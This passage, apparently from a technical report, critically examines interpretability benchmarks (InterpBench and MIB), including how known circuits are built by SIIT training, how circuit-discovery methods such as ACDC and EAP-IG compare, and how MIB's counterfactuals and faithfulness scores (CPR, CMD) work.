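A circuit can fail these strict tests without being arbitrary. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% as many edges as the whole model. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the data gave no significant evidence against the circuit, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often the tests would miss a real fault.

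The failures on minimality matter most for scoring. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit, and about 50% of those in the Greater-Than circuit, with little loss of faithfulness. Suppose half of a reference circuit's edges do nothing. A method that ranks the useful half first and all other edges in random order would have correctly identified the edges that matter. Its AUROC would be only 0.75, because the useful edges always rank above edges outside the reference circuit, while the useless ones do so on average only half the time.

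Reference circuits also leave out components that matter. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, patched each component of GPT-2 small on 10,000 IOI prompts and recorded how often the output changed. Patching a component in the IOI circuit changed the output 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for the other components, but some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it. Patching the first MLP block changed the output 99.9% of the time. Wang and colleagues did not study this block, so the reference circuit that Conmy and colleagues used doesn't include it, and a discovery method scores lower for finding it.

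### From a program to a trained model

The two compiled circuits passed every test because they were deliberately built into the models. Tracr compiles a program written in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a small language whose operations match what a transformer can do, into a set of transformer weights. An operation that fetches information from other positions becomes an attention head, and one that computes at each position separately becomes an MLP block. Researchers can therefore read the circuit from the program.

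Unlike trained models, however, these models have mostly zero weights and activations, and they use only a small part of their capacity. A method could do well on them by exploiting the zeros, and ACDC's perfect recovery under zero ablation may be an example.

InterpBench keeps the known circuits but puts them into trained weights. Gupta and colleagues started from interchange intervention training (IIT), a method that Geiger and colleagues published in 2022. An interchange intervention is activation patching under another name, and IIT applies the same patch to two models at once, the compiled one (the high-level model, *H*) and an ordinary transformer in training (the low-level model, *L*). The researchers decide in advance which component of *L* should play the role of each component of *H*. Write $M_{V \leftarrow s}(b)$ for the output of model $M$ on a base input $b$ when component $V$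 takes its value from another input $s$. For a component $V$ of the high-level model and its counterpart $\Pi(V)$ in the low-level model, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IIT}} = \text{Loss}\big(H_{V \leftarrow s}(b),\ L_{\Pi(V) \leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$

The loss is 0 if the patch changes both outputs in the same way. Training on many pairs of inputs pushes each chosen component to perform the same function as its counterpart.

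IIT never patches the components that have no counterpart, so nothing stops them from taking part in the computation. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a high-level model that computes 3x + 2 and a low-level model with three nodes, only one of which should be in the circuit. Suppose node A is the one in the circuit and computes 3x + 2, node B computes x, node C computes −x, and the output is their sum. (These internal values are invented.) The extra terms cancel, so the model is always right:

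| Run | A | B | C | Output | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1, no patch | 5 | 1 | −1 | 5 | 5 |
| x = 1, A patched from x = 4 | 14 | 1 | −1 | 14 | 14 |
| x = 1, B patched from x = 4 | 5 | 4 | −1 | 8 | 5 |

IIT tests only the patch to A, which produces the same output as the high-level model, so the loss is 0 even though B and C also affect the output. If a benchmark listed this model's circuit as "A only", a method that correctly reported B and C would lose points.

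Gupta and colleagues' strict version, SIIT, adds a loss for components outside the circuit. It patches such a component, $W$, and compares the output with $y_b$, the right answer for the base input:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}} = \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\ L_{W \leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$

In the table, patching B moves the output from 5 to 8, so the penalty under a squared-error loss is 9. Training can remove the penalty by making B stop varying with x, and the same goes for C. A third loss penalizes wrong answers when no patch is in place. Gupta and colleagues trained each of their 16 main models until it met two conditions on validation data: it matched the compiled model under every patch inside the circuit, and it kept the right answer under every patch outside it.

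The strictness loss still lets a component outside the circuit contribute a constant. For example, node A could compute 3x while node B, outside the circuit, always outputs 2. Patching B would then replace a 2 with a 2, so the loss would be 0 even though the output depends on B. A component may also be constant on the training inputs but vary on others.

Patching one outside component at a time also leaves a gap, because two components can back each other up, as in the min(a + b, 1) example, so that patching either alone changes nothing. To discourage such backups in the models they added after the main 16, Gupta and colleagues patched a random selection of outside components together, giving each a 50% chance of inclusion.

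### The models in InterpBench

InterpBench contains 86 models, 85 of which come from Tracr programs. GPT-4 wrote 26 of these programs, and the other 59 come from the existing TracrBench collection. Gupta and colleagues ran their comparison on 16 of the GPT-4 programs and added the other 69 models later. The programs in the comparison perform tasks such as computing the share of x's so far, removing repeated neighbours from a sequence, labelling tokens as rare, common or frequent, spotting spam by keywords, and copying the input unchanged. The trained models have up to four attention heads per layer, while the compiled ones usually have one or two, so some heads in the trained models lie outside the circuit.

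The remaining model performs IOI and has six layers with four heads each. Its circuit is a simplified, three-step version of the one in GPT-2 small. One component finds the repeated name, another passes that information on, and the third raises the scores of all names except the repeated one. Each step corresponds to a whole layer of the trained model.

Many of the InterpBench models have the same circuit as another model in the collection. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) examined the 84 models, leaving out IOI, that come from distinct pairings of a model with a compiled program. They excluded 48 because each had the same circuit as one of eight models they kept, and one more because the released model was defective. An average over all 86 models would count those few circuits many times. Many of the TracrBench programs apply a single function,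 such as a square, a cube or a sine, to every number in a list, which may explain why so many circuits are the same.

Gupta and colleagues checked that the circuits were really there by patching components one at a time. In the 16 main models, patching a component outside the circuit almost never changed the output. The largest effect was 9%, in the model that computes the share of x's. Patching a component inside the circuit changed the output every time in most of the models. Models trained with plain IIT failed the check because patching some components outside the circuit had large effects.

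The known circuits in InterpBench are not always faithful under harsher ablations. With zero ablation, components outside the circuit often mattered, as one would expect if they supply constants. Gupta and colleagues concede that this may mean the circuits are "not entirely true", but they also point out that researchers widely regard zero ablation as unreliable. When they replaced all the outside components with their average values at once, seven of the 16 models kept more than 90% accuracy. The copying model fell to 63%. The share-of-x's model fell to 0% when an answer had to be within 0.05 of the original, and reached 84% only with a tolerance of 0.25, which is wide for a number between 0 and 1. If the outside components were constant, replacing them with their averages would have changed nothing, so the drop in accuracy suggests that some of them vary and that their effects show up only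 in combination. Gupta and colleagues attribute the drop to pushing the model's activations outside their usual range.

InterpBench tests realism by comparing SIIT and compiled models with "natural" transformers trained on the same tasks in the ordinary way. On the share-of-x's task, the weights of one MLP matrix had nearly the same distribution in the SIIT model as in the natural one (a KL divergence of 0.16, against 6.87 for the compiled model). The paper also runs ACDC on all the models at many thresholds, ablates whatever ACDC rejects, and measures the remaining accuracy. Over five tasks, the correlation with the natural models' accuracy averaged 0.80 for SIIT models and 0.57 for compiled ones. This is good evidence that SIIT models are more realistic than compiled ones. But the natural models are also tiny and perform one task each, so the comparison doesn't show how closely SIIT models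 resemble language models.

### Which methods recovered the built-in circuits

Gupta and colleagues ran five methods on the 16 main models: ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG, and two versions of subnetwork probing, one that masks components (node-level) and one that masks edges (edge-level). They scored each method by AUROC over edges and compared the methods statistically. The effect size in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen AUROC from ACDC is higher than a randomly chosen one from the other method, so 0.5 means no difference.

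| Method compared with ACDC | p-value | Effect size in favour of ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| Node-level subnetwork probing | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
| Edge-level subnetwork probing | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| EAP-IG | 0.10 | 0.56 |

ACDC clearly beat node-level subnetwork probing. Conmy and colleagues' comparison had been too small to show which was better, and Gupta and colleagues cite the new result as a reason to use more tasks and better ground truth. EAP did badly against every other method and had only an 11% chance of beating EAP-IG in a random draw.

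The lead over edge-level probing is much less secure. Gupta and colleagues name the Mann-Whitney test, which treats the two sets of scores as unrelated, but an effect size of 0.54 would not be significant under that test with 16 tasks. Their p-values appear to come from the signed-rank test, which compares two methods task by task. The smallest p-value they report, 0.000031, is the lowest that test can give for 16 tasks. Comparing task by task makes sense because some tasks are harder than others for every method. Still, the paper makes ten comparisons between methods, and a p-value of 0.03 would not be significant after a standard correction for that many, whereas 0.0004 would.

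Sixteen tasks were too few to tell EAP-IG and ACDC apart (p = 0.10), so the result doesn't establish Gupta and colleagues' further conclusion that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks. The ranking of the methods also varied by task. Every method except EAP beat ACDC on deciding whether a word's length is odd or even.

They attribute EAP's poor results to very small gradients in these models, possibly because training continued until the models were perfect. EAP used the cross-entropy loss on the classification tasks, and that loss is nearly flat once a model is confident and right. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9999, the gradient of the loss with respect to that answer's logit has a magnitude of only 0.0001. EAP-IG avoids this problem by also taking gradients at points between the two prompts, where the model is less sure, and ACDC doesn't use gradients.

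Small gradients can only be part of the explanation. If every gradient shrank by the same factor, the ranking of edges and the AUROC would stay the same. Small gradients can lower the AUROC only if they shrink unevenly, so that some important edges rank below unimportant ones, or if they become so small that rounding errors distort the ranking.

### Later results for EAP

A 2026 rerun gave a very different result for EAP. Tan and colleagues tested the same five methods on 16 models, 15 from InterpBench and one they had trained the same way. They avoided near-duplicates by choosing models whose programs and circuits were unrelated. The median AUROC was 0.979 for ACDC, 0.975 for EAP-IG, 0.960 for EAP, and about 0.85 for both forms of subnetwork probing. EAP's mean was lower, at 0.896, which suggests that it did much worse than usual on a few models.

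The reason for the change is unclear. The two comparisons use different sets of models, and Tan and colleagues also used separate validation models to decide, for each method, whether to rank edges by raw or absolute score and how to assemble the circuit. But EAP's failure in the original comparison does not generalize across InterpBench models.

Even the way the ROC curve was drawn affected the ranking of methods. The figures above use every distinct score as a cut-off, but Tan and colleagues' main analysis used ten fixed circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. In that analysis, EAP-IG had the highest median and ACDC fell behind a method the team had developed. InterpBench graphs are so small that some of these sizes are meaningless. The typical graph in the test set had 262 edges, so 0.1% and 0.2% both come to less than one edge.

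High AUROCs can also hide poor circuits. The typical reference circuit in this test contained 5.7% of the model's edges, so a method can rank most false edges correctly and still put a fair number of them near the top. In the ten-edge example, the AUROC was 0.94 but one of the two top-ranked edges was wrong. Tan and colleagues found the same pattern when they allowed each method no more edges than the true circuit has:

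| Method | Median AUROC (all cut-offs) | Share of chosen edges that are correct | Share of true edges found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

A researcher who trusted these circuits would be missing more than 40% of the mechanism.

MIB includes one model with a known circuit, an IOI model that Mueller and colleagues trained in the InterpBench style. On this model, EAP scored an AUROC of 0.73, EAP-IG-inputs 0.71 and EAP-IG-activations 0.81. Gupta and colleagues credit their version of EAP-IG to Marks and colleagues, who proposed the activations variant, so EAP-IG's clear win in InterpBench may not carry over to the inputs variant. All three scores are well below the medians in Tan and colleagues' rerun. With only one model, it is unclear whether IOI, the training or the particular circuit is responsible for the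 lower scores.

### What a failure on a small model means

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge the limits of InterpBench. Its models are tiny, and each performs one algorithm, whereas a language model performs many tasks with the same components. InterpBench therefore does not test whether a discovery method can separate the circuit for one task from everything else those components do. Bayat Makou and colleagues also note continuing concerns that results on synthetic models may not transfer to naturally trained ones.

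Gupta and colleagues reply that a method that cannot find the right circuit in such a simple model will not give faithful results on the largest ones. On this view, InterpBench is a minimum standard that a method can meet and still fail on larger models. The argument is sound when the difficulty in the small model also occurs in large ones. For example, if a method misses an edge because two components back each other up, it will probably miss such edges in GPT-2 small, where backups also occur.

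A low score on InterpBench is weaker evidence against a method when the failure comes from how the small model was made. Gupta and colleagues attribute EAP's low scores to gradients that vanished because the model was trained until its predictions were perfect. Language models rarely predict the next word with that much certainty. Syed and colleagues had already found that EAP recovers human-found circuits about as well as ACDC. Those circuits are an imperfect reference, but they come from models that were not trained to fit a chosen circuit. A low InterpBench score is therefore a reason to look for the cause before ruling a method out.

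## The tasks, prompts and models in MIB

MIB's circuit track gives every discovery method the same prompts, counterfactuals and tests. Four of its five models are ordinary language models whose true circuits are unknown: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The fifth, trained on IOI in the style of InterpBench, has a known circuit. InterpBench's own models also have known circuits, but those models are tiny and each runs a single algorithm.

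MIB has four tasks. Two are IOI and arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits. MCQA (multiple-choice question answering) consists of simple questions about the colours of objects. ARC (the AI2 Reasoning Challenge) consists of school science questions, split into an Easy and a Challenge set. Mueller and colleagues chose tasks that vary in type of reasoning, difficulty and answer format.

### Why two of the tasks are unfamiliar

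Mueller and colleagues included IOI and arithmetic because researchers had studied them extensively, and MCQA and ARC because researchers had not. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, a report on a 2025 competition that used MIB, does mention a few earlier studies of multiple-choice answering.

A well-studied task lets researchers compare a new circuit with earlier findings. The drawback is that researchers developed the methods on the same task, testing ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG on IOI when they introduced them. Mueller and colleagues warn about hill-climbing on narrow distributions, which means making repeated small changes to raise a score on one kind of prompt. A method improved this way may do well on IOI sentences but no better than its predecessors on other tasks. MCQA and ARC gave a fairer comparison when MIB came out, because nobody had yet adjusted a method to them. That advantage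 shrinks as researchers use the benchmark to develop new methods.

Each task has a training split for finding circuits, a validation split for tuning a method's settings, and two test splits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* gives these sizes:

| Task | Training | Validation | Public test | Private test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Addition | 34,400 | 4,920 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
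| Subtraction | 17,400 | 2,484 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| MCQA | 110 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| ARC Easy | 2,251 | 570 | 1,188 | 1,188 |
| ARC Challenge | 1,119 | 299 | 586 | 586 |

MCQA has only 260 items. If scores vary equally from prompt to prompt, an average over 50 prompts has about 4.5 times the sampling error of an average over 1,000 (the square root of 1,000/50). A small difference between two methods on MCQA is therefore weaker evidence than the same difference on IOI. The small training split may also handicap methods that learn a mask over edges, which must set a separate value for every edge. Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, count 386,713 edges in Llama-3.2 1B, a much smaller model than the Llama in MIB.

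### What changes between the two prompts

MIB fixes a counterfactual prompt for every item, so that all methods use the same comparison. The counterfactual's activations replace those of everything outside the circuit, and its right answer serves as the "wrong" answer in the logit difference. If the original prompt's answer is "Mary" and the counterfactual's is "John", the ablated parts push the model towards "John", but the model still answers "Mary" if the circuit is good.

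The standard way to reverse the answer in IOI is to make Mary the giver instead of John. The two prompts then differ only in which name appears twice, so patching identifies the components that depend on that difference.

An arithmetic prompt looks like "What is the sum of 13 and 25?", with 38 as the answer. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026), which reuses MIB's data, describes the counterfactuals for subtraction as random operands, meaning that other numbers replace the original ones. The same change to the addition prompt might give "What is the sum of 41 and 16?", with 57 as the answer. Patching then affects every component whose output depends on the numbers, including those that read them, those that add them and those that write out the result.

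Comparing two prompts that both contain the word "sum" cannot reveal a component that merely recognises that word. To find it, a researcher would have to keep the numbers and change the operation. For example, a pair of prompts that asks for the sum of 25 and 13 (38) and then their difference (12) would isolate the choice of operation.

Subtraction has about half as many training prompts as addition, probably because its answers cannot be negative, which rules out nearly half of all pairs of numbers.

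MCQA is meant to test whether a model can answer multiple-choice questions without outside knowledge. One prompt contains the statement that a box is brown, a question about the box's colour, and the options gray (A), black (B), white (C) and brown (D). The answer, D, follows from the prompt.

ARC uses the same four-option format but requires some knowledge of science. An invented example is "Which of these gives off its own light?", with the Moon, a mirror, the Sun and a window as options A to D. MIB treats ARC's Easy and Challenge sets as separate tasks because models are much more accurate on the Easy set.

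For the multiple-choice tasks, MIB creates counterfactuals by changing only the labels of the options. Wu and Barez describe these counterfactuals as rewordings that do not affect the meaning, such as replacing A, B, C and D with 1, 2, 3 and 4. In the question about the box, the right answer changes from "D" to "4".

This contrast is odd because brown is the fourth option in both prompts. Suppose one component identifies the fourth option as correct, and a later one retrieves and outputs the fourth label. The first component's output is "fourth" in both runs, so ablating it has no effect. A circuit could therefore get a perfect score with only the second of these components.

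The measure has a similar gap, since it compares "D" with "4" and never with "A", "B" or "C". A component that raises all four letters above all four digits would improve the score without helping the model choose among the options.

The same applies to the scientific knowledge that ARC requires. A model needs the fact that the Sun gives off light whether the label is "C" or "3". If it stores that fact separately from the labels, the components that retrieve it can stay outside the circuit and still function, since the counterfactual prompt requires the same fact. MCQA and ARC differ in how much knowledge they require, but with these counterfactuals, the circuits found for both tasks may do much the same thing, which is to write the right kind of label. The extent of this depends on the model. If it never represents "the fourth option" separately from the letter "D", changing the labels also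 changes the signals that select the answer, and patching will detect them.

### The counterfactual as part of the task

Zhang and colleagues define a task as a distribution of prompts, a rule that fixes the right answer to each, and a measure of success. They treat the source of the replacement activations as a separate setting. In MIB it isn't separate, because the measure includes the answer to the counterfactual prompt. Changing the counterfactual therefore changes what the circuit has to explain, even if the original prompts stay the same.

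Suppose a toy model handles IOI in two steps. One component records which of the two opening names repeats, and another uses this to copy the other name to the output. The table shows both components on the original prompt and on two counterfactuals. One makes Mary the giver, and the other keeps John as the giver but replaces Mary with a random name, Alice.

| Component | Original | Mary is the giver | Alice replaces Mary |
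|---|---|---|---|
| Records which opening name occurs again | second | first | second |
| Copies the other name | Mary | John | Alice |

When Mary is the giver, the outputs of both components change. Patching the first component's output from that run into the original run makes the second component copy "John", so both belong in the circuit.

When Alice replaces Mary, the first component has the same value in both runs, so patching it does nothing. A circuit that contains only the copying component is therefore perfectly faithful. This counterfactual is reasonable for studying why the model prefers "Mary" to a random name that isn't in the sentence. The answer is largely that a component copies a name from the prompt. But copying doesn't explain why the model produces "Mary", because "John" is also in the prompt and the model has to rule it out.

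The choice of counterfactual also has large effects in GPT-2 small. Its IOI circuit includes four induction heads, which attend to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) compares two kinds of counterfactual for this circuit: the prompts Wang and colleagues used, which have three different names and so no repetition, and symmetric token replacement, which exchanges a word for another of the same type. With symmetric token replacement, ranking heads by the effect of patching leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26, the number of heads in the circuit. With the three-name prompts, one of the four ranks second.

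*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* attributes the difference to interactions. The induction heads affect the output almost entirely in combination with other components, and these combined effects nearly vanish under symmetric replacement. Leaving out the induction heads would therefore raise a method's score on a benchmark that used symmetric replacement but lower it on one that used three-name prompts.

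Three-name prompts also have a drawback. If Mary and John went to the store and Emma then gives an apple to someone, the recipient could be either Mary or John. The counterfactual therefore has no single right answer, so MIB's measure would need another rule for choosing the wrong answer to compare with "Mary".

Multiple-choice questions involve a similar trade-off. Wu and Barez replace the stem, the part of the question before the options. In the example about the box, one could change the stated colour from brown to white and keep the options and letters. The answer would move from D to C, so a circuit would have to include whatever matches the colour to an option. Wu and Barez also use a different measure, the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones, which directly tests the choice among the letters.

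A new stem is easy to write for a question about a coloured box but harder to write for a natural question, because the model may keep favouring the same option for other reasons. Wu and Barez give examples from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, using Llama-3.2 1B. On one marketing question, the model's preference for the right option was 0.96 with the original prompt and still 0.53 with the counterfactual, which they attribute to a bias towards certain positions in the list. On another, the preference rose from 0.17 to 0.39. Relabelling the options avoids this problem because "D" cannot be the right label in a list numbered from 1 to 4. MIB's counterfactuals give every item a definite second answer, but they address a narrower question.

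### The private test set

Anyone can download MIB's training, validation and public test splits, but users cannot access the private test split. Researchers upload their circuits, or their scores for each edge or component, to an online leaderboard, and the organisers run the evaluation. The rules of the 2025 competition, set out in BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025), allowed each participant at most two submissions a week. Without a limit, a team could submit hundreds of slightly different circuits and keep the one that happened to score highest.

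For IOI, the private split also contains names and objects that do not appear in the public training or test data. A method might select edges that matter specifically for "Mary" or "apple" and would be less useful on new words. Mueller and colleagues can therefore check whether a circuit works for names in general.

The change seems to matter little in practice, at least for EAP-IG-inputs. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, the entry by Mondorf, Wang and colleagues that combined several methods, lists scores for EAP-IG-inputs on both test splits. Higher scores mean better circuit performance. On IOI, GPT-2 small scored 1.85 on the public split and 1.89 on the private one, while Qwen-2.5 scored 1.63 and 1.73. These circuits evidently did not depend on the particular names in the public data.

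New names and objects are a mild test, however, because the sentence can still have the same structure, with two people going somewhere and one giving something to the other. A circuit could pass this test and still fail on sentences that mention the recipient an extra time, which caused GPT-2 small to make mistakes in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

MIB's private ARC questions may not be new. ARC has been public since 2018, and MIB's two test splits together are the same size as ARC's original test set, with 2,376 Easy and 1,172 Challenge questions. Keeping one split private hides which questions count towards the score, but a determined entrant could find them all.

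### Which models are tested on which tasks

Five tasks (counting ARC Easy and ARC Challenge separately, and addition and subtraction together) and four language models would make 20 pairs. MIB uses 11 of them:

| Task | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 |
| Arithmetic | no | no | no | yes | 1 |
| MCQA | no | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
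| ARC Easy | no | no | yes | yes | 2 |
| ARC Challenge | no | no | no | yes | 1 |
| Pairs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 11 |

Most of the gaps come from a requirement that the model be able to do the task. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* puts the threshold at 75% accuracy. The requirement makes sense because a circuit is supposed to explain how a model performs a task, and a model that guesses has no procedure to explain.

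Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC Challenge was too low for MIB, although it was well above chance. Zhang and colleagues scored the model only on its choice among the four labels and found that it got 430 of the 1,119 training questions wrong. That is an accuracy of about 62%, compared with 25% for guessing.

Llama-3.1 on IOI looks like an exception. It gets only 71% of the prompts right when it can generate any word, yet MIB keeps this model-task pair, probably because free generation is a stricter test than the one MIB applies to circuits. After "John gave an apple to", a model can reasonably continue with "the" or "his", but a test of free generation would count either as an error. The logit difference, which MIB uses for circuits, compares only the two names. A model that ranks "the" first and "Mary" well ahead of "John" therefore fails the free-generation test but still has a clear preference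 between the names for a circuit to explain.

Each answer must also be a single token, because the logit difference compares two tokens at one position. All the names in MIB's IOI prompts are single tokens in every model. Zhang and colleagues restrict subtraction to Llama-3.1 because numbers are split into digits by Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5. These two models would begin the answer 38 with the token "3". If the counterfactual's answer were 57, the measure would compare "3" with "5" and cover only the tens digit. If it were 31, both answers would start with "3" and the difference would always be zero.

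The accuracy requirement also leaves few mistakes to study. Zhang and colleagues tested whether circuits reproduce a model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. They dropped addition and MCQA because the public test splits contained only seven and five errors, respectively. They found many more errors with Gemma-2 on ARC Challenge, a pair that MIB leaves out. For that pair, a circuit with 1% of the edges made the same choice as the model on 80.3% of the questions the model got right, but on only 54.4% of those it got wrong.

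Some of these gaps arise because the model chose its wrong answers by narrower margins. For Llama-3.1 on ARC Challenge, a circuit with 2% of the edges agreed with the model on 80.0% of its right answers and 54.9% of its errors. When Zhang and colleagues counted only the right answers with margins as narrow as those of the errors, agreement fell to 46.7%.

The 11 pairs are spread unevenly across tasks and models. IOI makes up four of them, so it gets more than a third of the weight in an average over all pairs. The three multiple-choice tasks (MCQA and the two ARC sets) make up another six. Arithmetic, the only task outside these two formats, appears once, with the scores for addition and subtraction averaged together. GPT-2 small, the model in which researchers have studied circuits most closely, appears only on IOI. Llama-3.1 is the only model paired with every task, so it is the only one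 in which all the tasks can be compared.

Many results cover even fewer models and tasks. BlackboxNLP let participants submit circuits for a subset, and Mondorf and colleagues list three model-task pairs as mandatory: GPT-2 small on IOI, Qwen-2.5 on IOI, and Qwen-2.5 on MCQA. Two of these pairs use IOI, the task on which researchers had already developed most of the methods. Of the three teams in the circuit track, two have published scores for three pairs each and one for nine.

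## Scoring when the true circuit is unknown

The four ordinary language models in MIB have no answer key, so Mueller and colleagues score their circuits by faithfulness.

### The faithfulness ratio

Let $m$ be the logit difference between the right answer to the original prompt and the right answer to the counterfactual prompt. For a circuit $C$ in a model $N$, faithfulness is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

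where $m(C)$ is the value with only the circuit intact, $m(N)$ is the value for the full model, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the value with every component ablated. A circuit scores 0 if it does no better than the fully ablated model and 1 if it matches the full model.

Suppose the model's logit difference, "Mary" minus "John", is 3 on an IOI prompt and −3 on the counterfactual. Giving every component its counterfactual value reproduces the counterfactual run, so $m(\varnothing)$ is −3. A circuit with a logit difference of 1.5 has a faithfulness of (1.5 + 3)/(3 + 3), or 0.75. Wang and colleagues used a simpler ratio, the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's, to get 87% for the human-found IOI circuit. By that ratio, the circuit in this example would score 1.5/3, or 50%.

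Faithfulness can exceed 1 because models contain components that make the right answer less likely, such as the two heads in GPT-2 small that lower the correct name's logit. In a hypothetical model where contributions are additive, helpful heads might add 5 to the logit difference and opposing heads subtract 2. On the counterfactual prompt, where "John" is right, the helpful heads would subtract 5 and the opposing heads would add 2.

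| Contents of the circuit | Logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 5 − 2 = 3 | 1 |
| Nothing | −5 + 2 = −3 | 0 |
| All the helpful heads | 5 + 2 = 7 | 1.67 |
| Three-fifths of the helpful heads | 3 − 2 + 2 = 3 | 1 |
| The opposing heads | −5 − 2 = −7 | −0.67 |

Leaving out the opposing heads removes their usual effect and also substitutes their counterfactual values, which lower the score of "John" relative to "Mary". A circuit containing only the helpful heads therefore favors the correct name more strongly than the full model does.

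Real circuits can overshoot a faithfulness of 1 by even more. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for a Pythia-70m circuit that handles one kind of temporarily ambiguous sentence. In the same paper, faithfulness approached 1 slowly and unevenly as a lower threshold let more parts into the circuit.

### Two aims and two scores

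Whether a faithfulness score of 1.67 is better than 1 depends on what the circuit is for. Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers had used faithfulness for two aims. Some wanted to find the components that help a model do a task. Others wanted to explain what the model does, so they looked for every component with a strong effect, including those that cause mistakes. Some studies mixed the two, for example by searching for all influential components and then scoring the circuit on performance.

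MIB has a separate score for each aim. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) averages faithfulness over circuit sizes, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) averages the gap between faithfulness and 1, and 0 is best. If $C_k$ is the circuit that a method builds from a share $k$ of the model's edges, then

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

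At its size, the circuit of helpful heads contributes 1.67 to CPR, compared with 1 for the full model. It also adds 0.67 to CMD, as would a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.33.

CMD only partly serves the aim of explaining the model, including its faults. In the table, a circuit with three-fifths of the helpful heads and none of the opposing heads has a faithfulness of exactly 1, because omitting the other helpful heads offsets omitting the opposing ones. A CMD near 0 shows that the circuits reproduce the model's average logit difference, but a circuit can do this without containing the parts that produce that difference in the model.

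Both scores cover many circuit sizes because a single cut-off could favour one method by chance. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes: 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, entrants submit only nine circuits. The tenth is the full model, whose faithfulness is always 1.

The trapezoidal rule computes an area from these points by joining neighbouring points with straight lines and multiplying the width of each strip by the average of its two heights. If faithfulness is 0.6 at 20% of the edges and 0.8 at 50%, the strip between them is 0.3 wide and adds 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 to CPR. The two faithfulness values are 0.4 and 0.2 away from 1, so the strip adds 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 to CMD.

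CPR has no known upper limit. EAP-IG-inputs scores 3.20 for Gemma-2 on IOI. The full model accounts for 0.25 of that, so faithfulness at the other nine sizes must have a trapezoidal-weighted average of about 3.9, which means these circuits behave very differently from the full model.

One such result could dominate an average over tasks. The MIB leaderboard therefore shows a second average, taken after a sigmoid function maps each score to between 0 and 1. A CPR of 3.20 becomes 0.96 and a CPR of 1 becomes 0.73. Mueller and colleagues call faithfulness "a fuzzy and unbound metric", which is why they also trained one model with a known circuit.

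### The price of a node

Methods that choose whole components need a size on the same scale as methods that choose edges. MIB counts a component as all of its outgoing edges. If a circuit includes only some of a component's neurons, each edge counts in proportion:

$$|C| = \sum_{(u,v) \in C} \frac{|N_u \cap N_C|}{|N_u|}$$

Here $N_u$ is the set of neurons in component $u$, and $N_C$ is the set of neurons in the circuit, where "neuron" means one number in a component's output. Dividing $|C|$ by the number of edges in the model gives the percentage.

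Early components therefore add many more edges to a circuit than late ones. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, counting three inputs for each head. A head in the first layer sends its output to 132 later heads, 12 MLP blocks and the final output, which makes 409 edges, or 1.26% of the total. That head alone exceeds the size limit for the four smallest circuits in MIB. A head in the last layer has only two outgoing edges.

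Mueller and colleagues run node methods on single neurons because several of the smallest circuits would be empty if they used whole nodes. In GPT-2 small, a first-layer head has 409 outgoing edges and its output has 768 numbers, so one of its neurons counts as 409/768, or about 0.53, of an edge. The smallest circuit can hold about 60 such neurons.

An edge method can keep only the one connection that matters, while a node method must count every outgoing connection of each component it keeps. Mueller and colleagues give this as the likely reason that node methods generally do poorly. Counting them all is reasonable, because they all stay intact during the test. But a low score doesn't show that a node method picked the wrong components. A researcher who wants to know which ten heads to study might still be better served by a node method.

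### What the area hides

The trapezoidal rule weights each circuit size according to its distance from the neighbouring sizes. The sizes in MIB are bunched at the low end, so small circuits get very little weight. The weights below, and the CMD scores derived from them, are this report's own calculations.

| Circuit size | Weight in the area |
|---|---|
| 0.1% to 2% (five sizes together) | 3.4% |
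| 5% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 7.5% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 100% | 25% |

Suppose a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0 with up to half of the edges, and only the full model has a faithfulness of 1. The distance from 1 stays at 1 until 50% of the edges are included, then falls in a straight line to 0 at 100%. The area under this curve is 0.499 + 0.5 × 0.5, which rounds to 0.75. Randomly chosen edges in GPT-2 on IOI also have a published CMD of 0.75, and their CPR is 0.25, which is the area the full model contributes on its own. Random circuits therefore apparently recover almost nothing, even with half of the edges.

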